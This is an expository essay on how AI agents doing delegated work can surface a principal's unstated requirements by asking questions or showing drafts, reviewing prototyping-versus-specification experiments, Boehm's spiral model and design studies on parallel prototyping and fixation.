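# Showing drafts to surface unstated requirements in delegated AI work

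## What delegated tasks leave unsaid and what a draft can reveal

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or a code editor. The principal is the person who delegates the task and whose wishes determine whether the result is good. Principals seldom write down everything they want. An unstated requirement is anything the result must satisfy but the instructions leave out. A task is underspecified if it has unstated requirements or if its wording allows several readings. Given an underspecified task, an agent can ask the principal a question, show a draft and wait for a reaction, or build the whole thing on its best guess. A draft here is any incomplete piece of work that the principal sees before the agent finishes the job. Software engineers faced the same choice with human clients decades ago, and much of the thinking about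 it comes from them.

Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to write the quarterly report for the board from the figures in the shared folder. The folder holds two spreadsheets that disagree about September, and the manager has not said which one to use. Nor has the manager said whether the agent may open the customer records behind the totals or correct a mistake in the source file, how long it should look for the cause of a dip in sales, or whether the report should be ready to send or a version to edit. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of how agents handle underspecified tasks, addresses many of these gaps by advising users to name the data sources, the permitted operations and the changes that need approval, describe the deliverable, and add a stopping rule if cost or delay matters.

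Any such checklist would miss other omissions. The board has always read its figures in thousands of euros. The manager dislikes breezy prose but cannot say exactly what makes it breezy. The company lost its largest customer in August, and the manager has not yet thought about how to present the loss.

The manager isn't careless for leaving these things out. In *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues point out that people normally talk this way. It saves everyone the tedium of spelling things out, and it works as long as both sides share an understanding of what stays unsaid. The colleague who wrote last quarter's report has that understanding, but an agent opening the folder for the first time may not.

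### Three kinds of unstated requirement

The thousands of euros are a requirement *known but not said*, which the manager could have stated in five words but never thought to. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which evaluates agents on requirements that users expect but never state, describes a similar case in which someone turns on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment but may still expect emergency contacts to get through. People are more likely to omit requirements that are familiar to them. Experts leave out what they consider common sense, according to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), and SOPHIST's *Eliciting Requirements*, a textbook chapter, describes a class of "basic features" that customers take for granted.

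The manager's dislike of breezy prose is a requirement *recognised only on sight*. The manager has it before the agent starts work and will readily apply it to any page they see, but can't turn it into an instruction. This is usually called tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi described by saying "we can know more than we can tell".

The treatment of the lost customer is a requirement *not yet formed*, because the manager doesn't yet have even an unstated preference about it. After seeing a draft with two pages on the loss, the manager may decide that the board should hear about it in person first, so the report must keep it short. In that case, the draft has helped produce the requirement. An agent would have trouble telling this apart from the reaction to breezy prose, since it would only see the manager rejecting a page in both cases.

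Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering concerned with establishing what a system has to do. Its practitioners call finding this out *elicitation*, and they do it through interviews, workshops, observation and trial versions. In *Unknown knowns*, Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh (2011) describe an obstacle to elicitation, the unknown known, which is something the customer knows but the analyst never hears. The customer may withhold it for advantage, may not realise that it matters, may try and fail to explain it, or may be unaware of knowing it. These cases cover requirements known but not said and requirements recognised only on sight. They don't cover requirements not yet formed, because they involve only knowledge the customer already has.

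A Norwegian case illustrates how much careful asking can miss. DNV, a company that certifies ships, was replacing the software that about 1,000 of its surveyors use on inspections. Its developers held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and then ran online user tests with the same group every two or three months. Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023), in *Knowns and Unknowns*, instead followed seven surveyors at work for more than 80 hours, crawling through storage tanks and climbing crane towers with them. They found that the surveyors had simplified and generalised when they talked about their job. Despite the workshop and the tests, for instance, the developers did not know that surveyors ignored the chat function meant for discussing problems with colleagues and preferred to phone them. So trying out a draft version can also fail to reveal what users need, at least when the person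 trying it sits at a desk sharing a screen and the real work happens inside a ship.

### Recalling a requirement and recognising a breach

A clarifying question asks the principal for missing information without showing them anything. It can work very well when the principal knows a requirement but has not stated it. "Which spreadsheet is right for September?" takes one line to ask and one to answer. But the agent has to think of the question, and it will not think to ask whether figures should be in thousands of euros unless something suggests that the unit is in doubt. If it asks whether there is anything else it should know, the principal has to search their memory for whatever might matter to someone unfamiliar with the work.

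People are better at recognising things than at recalling them. Universal Principles of Design's *Recognition Over Recall* attributes this to cues. A multiple-choice question, for example, is easier than a short-answer question because the options narrow the search through memory. A draft supplies cues in much the same way. Listing requirements is an open-ended search, but noticing a breach takes one comparison between the page and one's expectations. A manager who would never have listed the unit for figures as a requirement objects at once to a column of eight-digit numbers. The analogy is limited, because the finding about memory concerns things a person has met before, and a requirement not yet formed leaves nothing to recognise. In that case, the draft gives the principal something to think about.

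Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, give an invented example of how reacting to options can bring out unstated requirements. A student looking for housing tells a search tool only that she wants a low rent, though she would also like an unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university. The tool shows her the cheapest option, a furnished room at 400 Swiss francs, 17 minutes away. She objects to the furniture, so it shows her an unfurnished apartment at 600 francs, 14 minutes away. She objects to the distance, and the next option, a studio at 600 francs and five minutes away, is the one she would have picked from the full list.

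Suppose the tool had begun by asking whether she wanted a room, a studio or an apartment. She would have no preference, but she would say "apartment" because she wants an unfurnished place and thinks apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. The search would then lean towards places that are too far away or cost 800 francs. Her answer would be sincere but would mislead the tool, because the question forced her to turn her wish for an unfurnished place into a preference for apartments, which Viappiani and colleagues call a means objective.

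Reactions to drafts help only if the agent keeps track of them. In the apartment example, a tool that adjusts only the last option and ignores earlier objections would go from the 600-franc apartment to a closer one at 800 francs, then back to the first when the student complains about the price.

Software engineers call the general difficulty "I'll know it when I see it". Barry Boehm (1988), in *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement*, attributed the phrase to users who cannot say what they want, and recommended that developers give them a small working version early and let experience with it guide the next. Boehm (2000), in *Spiral Development*, shortened the phrase to IKIWISI and gave the standard example of users who are asked what screen layout they need for a new decision-support system and generally reply that they can't say but will know it when they see it. For compilers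 and secure operating systems, Boehm wrote in 1988, full written documents at the start are the most effective way to proceed. But for interactive programs, projects had produced elaborate specifications of poorly understood screens and then large quantities of unusable code.

### Matching the response to the gap

Designers of AI systems now face Boehm's problem on a larger scale, and they have answered it in many ways. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. They classified each system along six dimensions, one of which, the "gap", concerns details that the user has not specified. It can take three forms:

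- **Underconstrained:** the user has left a detail open and any reasonable choice will do. Someone adds a sound to a virtual scene by voice and leaves the volume to the system.
- **Underexpressed:** the user has a specific answer in mind that has not reached the system. A parent knows what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but cannot state the criteria.
- **Indeterminate:** the user has no answer yet but is not indifferent, and would accept some options and reject others. A designer arranges sketches on a canvas to find out what the concept is.

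"Underexpressed" covers both requirements that are known but not said and requirements recognised only on sight, while "indeterminate" covers requirements not yet formed. "Underconstrained" is the useful addition because it covers gaps where there is no requirement at all. If the manager doesn't care whether the charts are blue or green, the agent should pick a colour without asking.

The systems in the review tend to treat the three gaps differently. When intent is indeterminate, they mostly generate candidates for the user to choose from. When it is underconstrained, they fill in defaults or expose the open choices as structured controls, such as sliders. When it is underexpressed, they propose a reading for the user to confirm or correct. Across all three, Ram and colleagues found a common pattern in which systems produce something first and then ask the user to react. They attribute this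 partly to how easy generation has become, and they criticize it because systems make users recognize what they want in an output even when their intent is already well formed. For example, a manager who knows which spreadsheet is right should not have to read a five-page draft to say so.

They also note that, as a side effect, a user shown a different set of candidates would have ended up wanting something different. This matters most when the user has not yet formed a requirement and so has no settled standard for judging the candidates.

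The review gives limited support for matching drafts to gaps, because it shows only what designers assume about their users. Ram and colleagues coded the papers' descriptions of systems, which cannot reveal a user's actual state of mind, and they did not compare how well the mechanisms work. Most of the systems they read commit to a single mechanism. For future work, they suggest that a system diagnose the user's state and then choose between asking a question, offering a candidate, showing a preview and executing the task outright.

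A small study in *DuetUI* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how requirements take shape. Before building a system in which a user and an agent shape an interface together, the researchers asked 12 people, aged 20 to 27, to design their ideal interface for planning a trip and then for moving to a new city. Participants had a chatbot, a tool that turned descriptions into interactive mockups, a notepad and a drawing canvas. They thought aloud as they worked, in sessions of about an hour.

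All 12 participants worked in phases, starting with a basic goal and using the first result to find out what they wanted. One described looking at the result to "see how far it is from the final requirement" and then making changes. Another said that "after I see something, I might have different ideas." The first participant may have had the requirement all along, while the second seems to have still been forming one. A third kind of requirement was known but unstated. A participant asked for a way to bookmark posts and assumed that bookmarks could also be deleted, because "if you can add, you must also be able to remove."

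The study involved 12 young volunteers using a mockup tool, so it cannot show how common this pattern is among people who delegate work. It also had no group that answered questions instead of seeing a first version. It does record people forming requirements in response to something on a screen, which fits the argument from tacit knowledge and extends it.

### Asking, drafting, building, and the forms a draft can take

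The agent with the quarterly report has three options, and each takes some of the manager's time. If the agent asks, the manager has to write an answer. If it shows a draft, the manager has to read it, and if it guesses wrong, the manager has to send the report back. Asking suits the disputed September figures. Guessing suits the chart colours, as well as some gaps that the agent can fill from context. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) explores this kind of inference for software needs that people never state in interviews but that become apparent from how they describe their work and from the tools their organisation already has. Showing a draft suits the prose style and the lost customer.

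Modern Analyst's *Perfect Your Requirements and Designs With Prototypes* gives the usual reason for starting with sketches and models, which is that they are cheaper and faster to change than a finished product. But a sketch can only prompt objections to what it contains, so the form of the draft determines which requirements can surface.

| Form of draft | For the quarterly report | Requirements it can expose | What stays hidden |
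|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | Headings with a line under each | Scope, order, missing or unwelcome topics | Tone, depth, appearance |
| Finished sample | One section written to final standard | Tone, level of detail, units | Whether the other sections belong |
| Mockup | Page layout with placeholder figures | Length, choice of charts, look | Whether the real figures fit or exist |
| Plan | Steps, sources and intended changes | Data sources, permissions, approvals, order of work | Whether the result will please |
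| Test run | A report on one sales region, from raw data to finished page | Conflicts in the data, blocked access, slow steps | Problems that appear only at full size |

An outline with "Loss of our largest customer" as its second heading would raise that matter in seconds, but it would not show the manager that the prose was too breezy. That takes a finished sample, though one page is probably enough. Plans can reveal requirements about how the agent should do the job. Xu and colleagues give the example of an invented traveller whose agent lists the steps for planning a holiday in Barcelona. He sees the daily itinerary listed before the accommodation and moves the accommodation ahead of it. He skips a question about his budget because he does not know it yet, then sets it at about 1,000 euros after seeing some flights and hotels.

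Pictures of a product can leave basic requirements unstated. In *Up-Front Requirements*, the software developer James Shore describes a project whose requirements document included screenshots. A stakeholder signed the document, but the team learned long afterwards that this stakeholder had expected a web application, while they had built a Windows program. The screenshots showed what the program would look like but gave the reader no reason to wonder where it would run.

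Some requirements surface only when the principal can try a draft, such as a prototype that can be viewed or used as if it were the product. Boehm describes an information system from the early 1980s, for more than a thousand users, whose contract required a response in under one second. That figure came largely from surveys of what users needed. Meeting it would have taken more than 25 powerful minicomputers and brought the cost to nearly 100 million dollars. The customer and developer then built a prototype of the interface, let people use it, and found that a four-second response would satisfy users 90 percent of the time. A system with that response time would cost 30 million dollars. The survey answers had become a firm requirement, but users needed to experience a four-second wait to know whether it was tolerable.

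## Prototypes against written specifications: the 1984 experiment

Companies rarely pay to build the same system twice, so nobody knows how the information system with the four-second response would have turned out without its prototype. University teachers can make the comparison by setting several teams the same assignment. In 1982, seven student teams at the University of California, Los Angeles, each wrote a version of the same small program. Four began with specifications, documents that set out what the program must do and how its parts fit together, and the other three began with a prototype. *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) reports that the prototyping teams put in about 45 percent less effort and delivered about 40 percent less code, and that their products performed about as well as the other teams' products.

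The program was an interactive version of COCOMO, a model Boehm had published a year earlier for estimating the time and labour a software project will need. Its user describes each part of a planned system by its size and by 16 ratings, such as staff skill and hardware limits. Boehm's book supplied the formulas and tables, but the students had to work out how people would enter, change and delete the ratings, what the output would look like, and how the program would respond to bad input.

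*Specify First or Build First?*, Kwan and Berry's survey of research on the question, describes the teams' ten-week timetable. The specifying teams presented a requirements document in week three and a design document in week six. The prototyping teams demonstrated a running prototype in week five and wrote neither document. The course leaders reviewed the documents and prototypes and gave feedback, roughly as a principal would on a draft. All seven teams then delivered a working program with manuals.

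*Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995) gives the averages below. For the ratings, the three original experimenters tried out each program together and then scored it separately from 0 to 10.

| Average per team | Specifying (4 teams) | Prototyping (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code delivered | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Hours worked | 584 | 325 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 |
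| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 |
| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 |

Each column of ratings adds up to about 18.2, so the prototyping teams earned the same total in a little over half the time. But a simple sum gives a point for convenience the same weight as a point for not losing the user's data, and few principals would weight them equally.

### What the prototypes brought out and what they left hidden

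The argument from recognition predicts the gains in ease of use and ease of learning. A reviewer will find little to object to in a sentence such as "the user enters the ratings for each component", but will object at once to having to type 16 ratings in a row and start again after one slip. Both sets of teams got feedback halfway through, so the difference probably arose partly because some reviewers were reacting to a prototype and others to a written specification.

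The prototyping teams wrote smaller programs because they had already built something and knew how much work a new feature would take. Kwan and Berry report that when someone proposed one, a specifying team would say, "Sure, that's just another sentence in the spec," while a prototyping team would say, "We'll put that in if we have time." Boehm later listed prototyping among the remedies for gold plating, or adding features that nobody needs. Some of what the prototyping teams left out must have been useful, though, since their functionality score was 1.3 points lower. O'Reilly's *Side Effects of Evolutionary Prototyping*, an extract from a book on rapid development, attributes shorter code to better design and more reuse. That explanation fits this experiment poorly, because the specifying teams produced more coherent designs.

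Robustness meant protection against crashes and lost data, and a prototype can easily mislead people about it. The person giving a demonstration types sensible numbers and saves the file in the right place, so nobody sees what happens otherwise. Writing a requirement down precisely can force the writer to consider those cases. Kwan and Berry describe an experiment at British Aerospace in which two teams specified the same security gateway, a system that decides whether a message goes out over a secure or an insecure line. One team also described the security functions in a formal language, a notation with exact rules. That team sent the customer about 60 questions, of which 14 percent, or roughly eight, concerned exceptional conditions. The other team sent about 40, of which 8 percent, or roughly three, did. Neither team built a prototype, so the comparison is not direct evidence about prototypes,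 but it suggests that careful writing can turn up questions an agent would otherwise never think to ask.

A prototype also hides how the program is put together. One traditional argument for a specification, according to Berry and Wing's *Specifying and Prototyping* (1984), is that it gives several programmers a common reference point, so each can work on one piece and rely on the rest. The experiment's results agree with this. The specifying teams joined their pieces more easily, and the prototyping teams did less planning and more testing and fixing. Yet when the experimenters asked the students which program they would most like to maintain, most chose a prototyped one, even though they thought the specified programs were better designed and more robust. Perhaps they preferred the program with less code to learn.

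### How much seven teams can show

Differences between people could explain much of this. Kwan and Berry mention a 1965 experiment in which one experienced programmer was 28 times as effective as another with equal experience. Each method had three or four teams of two or three people, so one unusually fast student could shift an average considerably.

The groups also differed before they started. Three of the four specifying teams had three members, while two of the three prototyping teams had only two. Per student, specifying took about 212 hours and prototyping 139, which reduces the saving from 44 percent to 34. The prototypers were also more experienced. They averaged 53 months of programming to the specifiers' 36, and 18 months to 7 in Pascal, the language they used. A more experienced team might well finish sooner by either method.

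Most of the saving came from the prototypers writing less code. By Mathiassen and colleagues' figures, they wrote 6.3 lines an hour and the specifying teams 5.8. At the slower rate, the prototypers' 2,064 lines would still have taken only about 355 hours, so the smaller program accounts for nearly nine tenths of the 259 hours saved. Kwan and Berry give the two rates the other way round, and Berry and Wing also have the prototypers as the slower group. If they are right, the smaller program accounts for the whole saving. Either way, prototyping did not make anyone much faster at programming. It may have helped teams decide what to leave out, which is a real saving only if the principal didn't want the missing features.

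The assignment also suited prototypes. The user interface took up 67 percent of the code in the specified programs and 74 percent in the prototyped ones, while the COCOMO calculations took up only 7 and 5 percent. Boehm's book had already defined those calculations, which are the part a specification handles best. Prototyping would probably have a smaller advantage, or none, for a payroll system with a simple screen and hundreds of tax rules.

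The ratings warrant some caution. The people who scored the programs had run the course and reviewed the earlier work, so they presumably knew which method each team had used. They were also judging the programs in place of actual users. Berry and Wing cite a separate study by Alavi that interviewed real users and systems analysts, who felt that prototyping improved communication during a project. Users were also more satisfied with the accuracy and helpfulness of the output. These interviews support the finding on satisfaction but don't test the savings in effort.

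Berry and Wing suspected that both methods work largely because they make the final program a second attempt. Someone who has written a complete specification or a working prototype, and has had a machine check it, has already worked through the whole problem once. Berry and Wing admitted that this was a conjecture, and the 1984 experiment could not test it because no team built a prototype without showing it to anyone. If much of the benefit comes from working through the problem twice, an agent doing delegated work could get that part by making a trial version for itself, without taking the principal's time. It would need to show the principal a draft only for the requirements that depend on the principal's reaction.

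### Mixing the two: the spiral model and later evidence

Boehm and colleagues did not conclude that prototypes should replace specifications. They recommended a mixture for most large projects and many small ones, with the risks of each project determining the proportions. Boehm's spiral model of 1988 turned that advice into a procedure. A project goes through repeated cycles, and in each one the developers

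1. set out the objectives, the alternatives and the constraints;
2. look for the uncertainties that could do most damage, and reduce them with a prototype, a simulation, a questionnaire or whatever else is cheapest;
3. build and check the next version of the product, which may be a document;
4. plan the next cycle and review everything with the people who have a stake in the result.

If the main danger is a bad interface, the developers build another prototype. Once that danger has passed and the main worry is whether the parts will fit together, they write specifications. The same reasoning can apply to different parts of one tool. When Boehm's company, TRW, was building a program to trace each requirement to the code that met it, the developers used prototypes to work out the "undo" options in full detail, because a mistake there would have been serious. They left most of the help messages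 and report formats for later.

The method relies on people knowing where the risks are. Boehm warned that an inexperienced team may elaborate the parts it understands and pass quickly over the parts it doesn't, which gives an illusion of progress while the project heads for disaster. A draft from an AI agent could fail in the same way, with polished pages on the easy parts and a vague paragraph on the part the principal most needed to see.

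Mathiassen and colleagues tried the spiral model on the original assignment in 1990, when five students at Aalborg University in Denmark built the COCOMO program again in two teams. The programs' average ratings were 7.17 for functionality, 7.84 for robustness, 7.00 for ease of use and 6.00 for ease of learning, all higher than the Californian averages for either method. The teams also worked 743 hours on average, more than twice as long as the prototyping teams of 1982. The students had better computers and fewer competing courses, and they had helped to design the experiment. Two of the three people who rated their work were their supervisors. Mathiassen and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the absolute scores and look instead at the balance between them. Robustness was the weakest point of the prototyped programs but the strongest of these, and ease of use did not suffer as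 a result.

That is encouraging for mixing the methods, but there were only two teams, and they wrote 4.6 and 9.3 lines an hour, a bigger difference than the one between the methods. Their diaries show that they judged risks mostly by intuition and sometimes had to start new spirals in parallel when new problems came up. It is therefore hard to say how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the students' ability and motivation.

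Other course experiments, published in 1992, compared specifying with prototyping in spiral cycles. The prototyping teams again needed less effort. Their programs were less complex and had fewer reported defects, and the customer rated their quality higher. The instructors also found that managing the cycles well was critical to a project's success.

Studies of professional projects suggest something similar. Kwan and Berry summarise a study of 29 products from 17 internet software companies in the 1990s. A panel of 14 industry observers compared each product with similar ones on the market, and tended to rate products higher if they had reached customers earlier in their development. A later study of another 29 projects linked early prototypes to higher productivity and fewer defects. It also linked written specifications to higher productivity, but that link disappeared once the researchers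 accounted for other practices. Both studies relied on questionnaires, and companies that prototype early may be better run in other ways.

Kwan and Berry also describe a case that supports writing the specification first. Berry asked a student, Lihua Ou, to write a drawing program and insisted on a complete user's manual before any code. Ou had planned two months for requirements but spent nearly five, going through 11 versions of the manual. The programming and testing then went so quickly that Ou finished on schedule after ten months. The case is weaker evidence than it appears, because Berry had already used earlier students' prototypes of the program and so knew very well what to ask for.

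Overall, the later studies support the 1984 finding that prototypes lead to products people like better, and the course experiments support the finding that prototyping takes less effort. The later studies do not support the finding that prototyped programs are less robust. When researchers counted defects, early prototyping was associated with fewer of them. Prototyped programs may be less robust only when teams stop too soon after the demonstration, although no study here tests that. Kwan and Berry concluded that there were too few studies to generalise, but judged prototypes especially valuable for user interfaces. They also wrote that nobody had studied the two methods together, overlooking the Aalborg experiment.

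### Prototypes generated from written requirements

The students of 1982 spent up to five weeks of a ten-week course on a prototype. Boehm expected automatic software generation, where it existed, to be used for rapid prototyping, and language models have now made that practical for interfaces. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces*, Kolthoff's (2026) dissertation at Clausthal University of Technology, starts from the effort of making prototypes by hand, which is greatest for the realistic ones that draw the best feedback. Kolthoff developed tools that search existing screens for a match to a written description, and others that use a language model to generate a new screen that a designer can edit. The generation methods were highly effective on a benchmark with ratings from many crowdworkers.

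The prototyping teams said "if we have time" because each feature meant hours of their own work, and this kept their programs small. A language model removes that restraint. Adding a feature takes only another sentence, so prototypes may now swell the way specifications used to. The principal then has more to look at, and looking has not become much faster. If a manager needs ten minutes to try out a prototype properly, six of them take an hour, however quickly the agent made them. Showing several at once may be worth that hour, but the agent can no longer treat its own effort as the main thing to conserve.

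Some of the checking can also be automated. Kolthoff built an agent that operates an interface as a user would and judges whether it meets each written requirement. If the agent finds that a required export button does nothing, the principal doesn't have to spend time discovering that. It cannot check requirements that nobody has written down, which are the ones where the principal's reaction is worth having. It might still help with the blind spot of 1982 by entering nonsense or closing the program halfway through a save before anyone sees a demonstration. To judge the results, the agent needs to know what should happen in such cases, and if the instructions don't cover them, it can ask the principal.

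## Showing one draft or several: experiments with designers

Showing several drafts takes more of the principal's attention than showing one. Two experiments by Steven Dow's group at Stanford University, in which people designed web advertisements, help show whether the extra attention is worthwhile.

### Feedback on several designs together

For *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (2010), Dow, Glassco and colleagues asked 33 people to design a banner ad for *Ambidextrous*, a student-led design magazine. Their average age was 22, and 14 had some experience of graphic or advertising design, though none was a professional. Everyone spent ten minutes on each of five trial ads, then had 15 minutes for a final one. The serial and parallel groups differed only in when they received critiques. The 17 people in the serial group received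 one after every trial ad. The 16 in the parallel group made three ads before receiving critiques of all three, then made two more and received critiques of both.

For each critique, an experimenter picked three statements from about 50 that professionals had written in advance. The statements gave general design advice and never compared ads, so the designers had to do any comparing themselves.

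The researchers ran the final ads on the social network MySpace for 15 days. The parallel group's ads drew 445 clicks per million showings and the serial group's drew 398. Four of the magazine's editors and three advertising professionals, who didn't know which group had made each ad, gave the parallel ads an average of 24.4 points out of 50 and the serial ads 21.7. The parallel designers had also tried more varied ideas. When online raters compared each person's six ads in pairs, the average similarity was 2.78 for the parallel group and 3.25 for the serial group, on a scale where 7 meant very similar.

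The click figures are weaker evidence than they look. Dow and colleagues found the difference statistically significant after adjusting for scores on a creativity questionnaire. But the campaign produced only 501 clicks, and a simple comparison of the totals suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. The first five days offer a fairer test, because both groups' ads appeared about equally often. In that period the parallel ads got 44 clicks and the serial ads got 26, a difference that one or two eye-catching ads could explain. It's also unclear whether variety helped, since people with more varied ads did not get more clicks or higher scores.

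The two groups differed most clearly in how they took criticism. In interviews, eight of the 17 serial designers described the feedback as negative, while none of the parallel designers did. One serial designer saw a remark that the client wanted a clever ad and took it as a polite way of calling theirs "stupid or ridiculous." People who show several designs may find it easier to treat criticism as advice. An AI agent probably doesn't need its confidence protected, so this part of the benefit may not apply to delegated work.

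### Making several drafts or showing them

An agent could save the principal some reading by making several drafts and showing only the best. In *Prototyping Dynamics*, Dow, Fortuna and colleagues (2011) tested this approach with 84 people designing ads for a non-profit called FaceAIDS. Each person designed alone for 30 minutes, met a partner to exchange critiques, and then made a final ad alone. Some made three ads and showed all of them, some made three and showed the one they thought best, and the rest spent the full half hour on a single ad.

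| | Made three, showed three | Made three, showed one | Made one, showed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per million showings | 1,072 | 735 | 775 |
| Average rating of final ads (1 to 7) | 3.89 | 3.63 | 3.71 |
| Features borrowed from partners | 32 | 18 | 19 |
| Change in rapport after the discussion | +0.89 | −1.75 | −2.11 |

People who made three ads and showed one explored more widely than those who made one, but their final ads were not measurably better. This counts somewhat against Berry and Wing's conjecture that prototypes help largely because they make the final product a second attempt. But ads have few hidden technical difficulties, so the conjecture may still hold for software.

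The experiment does not show whether people gained more from showing three ads or from seeing their partner's three. The features they borrowed suggest that seeing the extra ads was useful. The numbers are also small. The campaign drew 239 clicks in total, and FaceAIDS held back four ads because of their negative imagery, three of them from the group whose members showed only their best ad.

Experiments with physical prototypes have had different results. Dow's group had earlier compared the two methods on containers meant to protect a falling egg and found no difference in performance. In *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design*, Murphy, Floresca and colleagues (2022) think this was because small flaws such as loose tape could ruin a container. They asked 46 first-year engineering students to design a device that used rubber bands to launch a foam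 ball at a target ten feet away. Half the students received two 3D-printed prototypes at the same time, and the other half tested their first before designing their second. Everyone then designed a final device. Nine of the 23 students in the parallel group scored points in the competition, compared with three of the 23 in the other group. If one more student in the other group had scored, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

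These students tested their prototypes at home and could see where the ball landed, without anyone critiquing their designs. But when the test is whether the principal likes the result, an agent that makes three drafts and shows only one may lose much of the benefit of making three.

### Why comparison draws out requirements

The ad experiments mainly measured what designers did with feedback. Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues (2006), in *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right*, studied the people giving it. They drew three touch-screen controls for a home heating and cooling system on index cards. One used dials and clocks, another drop-down lists, and the third timelines with sliders. Thirty-six people each tried one design, and another 12 tried all three. A researcher acted as the computer, swapping the cards as people pressed the drawn buttons.

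All three designs got lower average ratings from people who had seen the alternatives, although for the drop-down lists the difference could have been chance. The timeline design's average rating fell from 7.9 to 6.9 out of ten. In the half of the sessions whose recordings the researchers analysed, people who saw only the timeline design made about six positive comments and two negative ones each, while those who saw it beside the others made about two positive and five negative.

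One reason is that a second design shows people that there is a choice. A participant who had seen all three designs accepted that drop-down lists for setting the time were consistent with the rest of their design, but said something that looked like a clock would be better. Someone who saw only the lists would have had little reason to think about clocks. A second draft is particularly useful for requirements people haven't yet formed, because it gives them something to compare the first with.

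People also find it easier to criticise a design when they see several. Tohidi and colleagues suggest that people who see three designs infer that nobody has committed to any of them, so criticising one won't disappoint the person running the test. None of the 36 people who saw a single design rejected it outright, but three of the 12 who saw all three rejected one. Principals may worry less about disappointing an AI agent, but they still have a practical reason to go easy on a single draft, because rejecting it means waiting for another.

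Comparing designs did not lead people to suggest more substantial improvements. The researchers had expected it to, and concluded that this kind of test is good for finding problems but not for getting solutions. This limitation may matter less with an AI agent, which can propose solutions itself once people have pointed out the problems. The extra criticism took more of people's time, since those who saw three designs had to carry out the same four tasks on each.

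### Fixation on the first draft

A draft can also stop the principal from thinking of something better. Design researchers call it *fixation* when people stay close to the first example they see and overlook alternatives. Suppose an agent organises the quarterly report by sales region. The manager might spend half an hour improving the regional sections without considering that the board would prefer a report organised by product line. An open question about what the board needs to decide might have revealed that preference.

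In a 1991 experiment, Jansson and Smith gave some designers a sample solution along with the problem. Those designers had about as many ideas as the others, but their ideas were more like the sample. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues used a similar method to test whether AI images would help. In 2023, they gave 60 people with some visual design experience 20 minutes to sketch as many chatbot characters as they could. Everyone saw a sample character with 14 distinctive features. A third worked without help, a third could search Google Images, and a third could use the image generator Midjourney.

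People who used Midjourney copied more from the researchers' sample than people without help. Image search had almost the same effect, so the result is little evidence about AI images in particular. The researchers estimated that unaided sketches repeated about a quarter of the sample's features, while sketches made with either tool repeated about a third. The evidence that Midjourney reduced the number and variety of ideas was weaker, with estimated probabilities of 76 and 86 percent. The main measure counted features copied from the sample, which everyone saw, and not from the AI's pictures. Evidence of copying from the AI's pictures came from interviews and sketches, where the researchers saw some people's fixation shift from the sample to the AI's output.

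The 2024 experiment used a version of Midjourney that is now several generations old, and researchers have since mostly studied different questions. *Inkspire* (2025), a paper on a sketching tool, reviews mixed results, including an experiment in which people using ChatGPT to think of ways to protect a falling egg had more ideas but stayed fixated on particular solutions. In *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026) ran a follow-up study with nine design students, who used either typed prompts or their own sketches to get images from an AI tool. Sketching tended to produce more ideas, but the results for variety, originality and quality were inconclusive, and the students strongly preferred typing. Neither paper repeats the 2024 experiment with a newer image generator.

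Fixation also does less harm in some delegated work than in a contest for original ideas. A manager who needs an ordinary quarterly report may be happy to stay close to a sensible first draft. Fixation is most dangerous when the draft reflects a choice the principal didn't know they had.

### Several distinct drafts

One way to counter fixation is to show several rough drafts that differ in important ways and mark the choices that separate them. Having several drafts is not enough by itself, since Midjourney returned four images for every prompt and people still copied. *Inkspire* (2025) attributes this partly to people reusing keywords from the design brief in their prompts, which would tend to produce four versions of much the same idea. Language models also tend to answer repeated requests with responses that are close in meaning. Developers can train a model to offer more useful options,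 but an agent can also choose the differences deliberately. One version of the report could open with the lost customer, another could mention the loss in a single line, and a third could leave it for the meeting. These would teach the agent much more than three versions that differ only in font.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the UI of GenUI*, compared two ways of generating app designs. In August 2025 they asked 12 interface designers and 12 product managers from one large software company to explore ideas for two apps, one to help office workers with stress and one to help parents plan weekends. Each participant used two tools for 20 minutes each. Google's Stitch turned a written prompt into one set of polished screens. The researchers' tool, MindSpan, started with a form about the app's users, goals and tasks. It then presented design choices as questions with several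 possible answers, such as what role the app should play in a parent's planning. Participants could combine the answers into different short written concepts before generating rough screens for any of them.

| Median agreement, from 1 to 7 | Stitch | MindSpan |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged me to compare alternatives | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Let me explore a wide range of directions | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Helped me consider ideas I would not have had | 4.0 | 5.5 |
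| Gave me a good understanding of the options overall | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Level of finish suited this stage of design | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Could use the screens to communicate ideas | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Could focus on concepts rather than fine details | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The first three differences favour starting with alternatives, and all were statistically significant. In interviews, ten participants said this approach had challenged their assumptions. One product manager said MindSpan had prompted them to consider what persona the app's AI should have, which the other tool would not have done. With Stitch, people mostly adjusted the design they had, and nobody started again with a new prompt. This may be partly due to the tool's limitations, because three people asked for larger changes, such as a map view, which Stitch ignored or failed to carry out.

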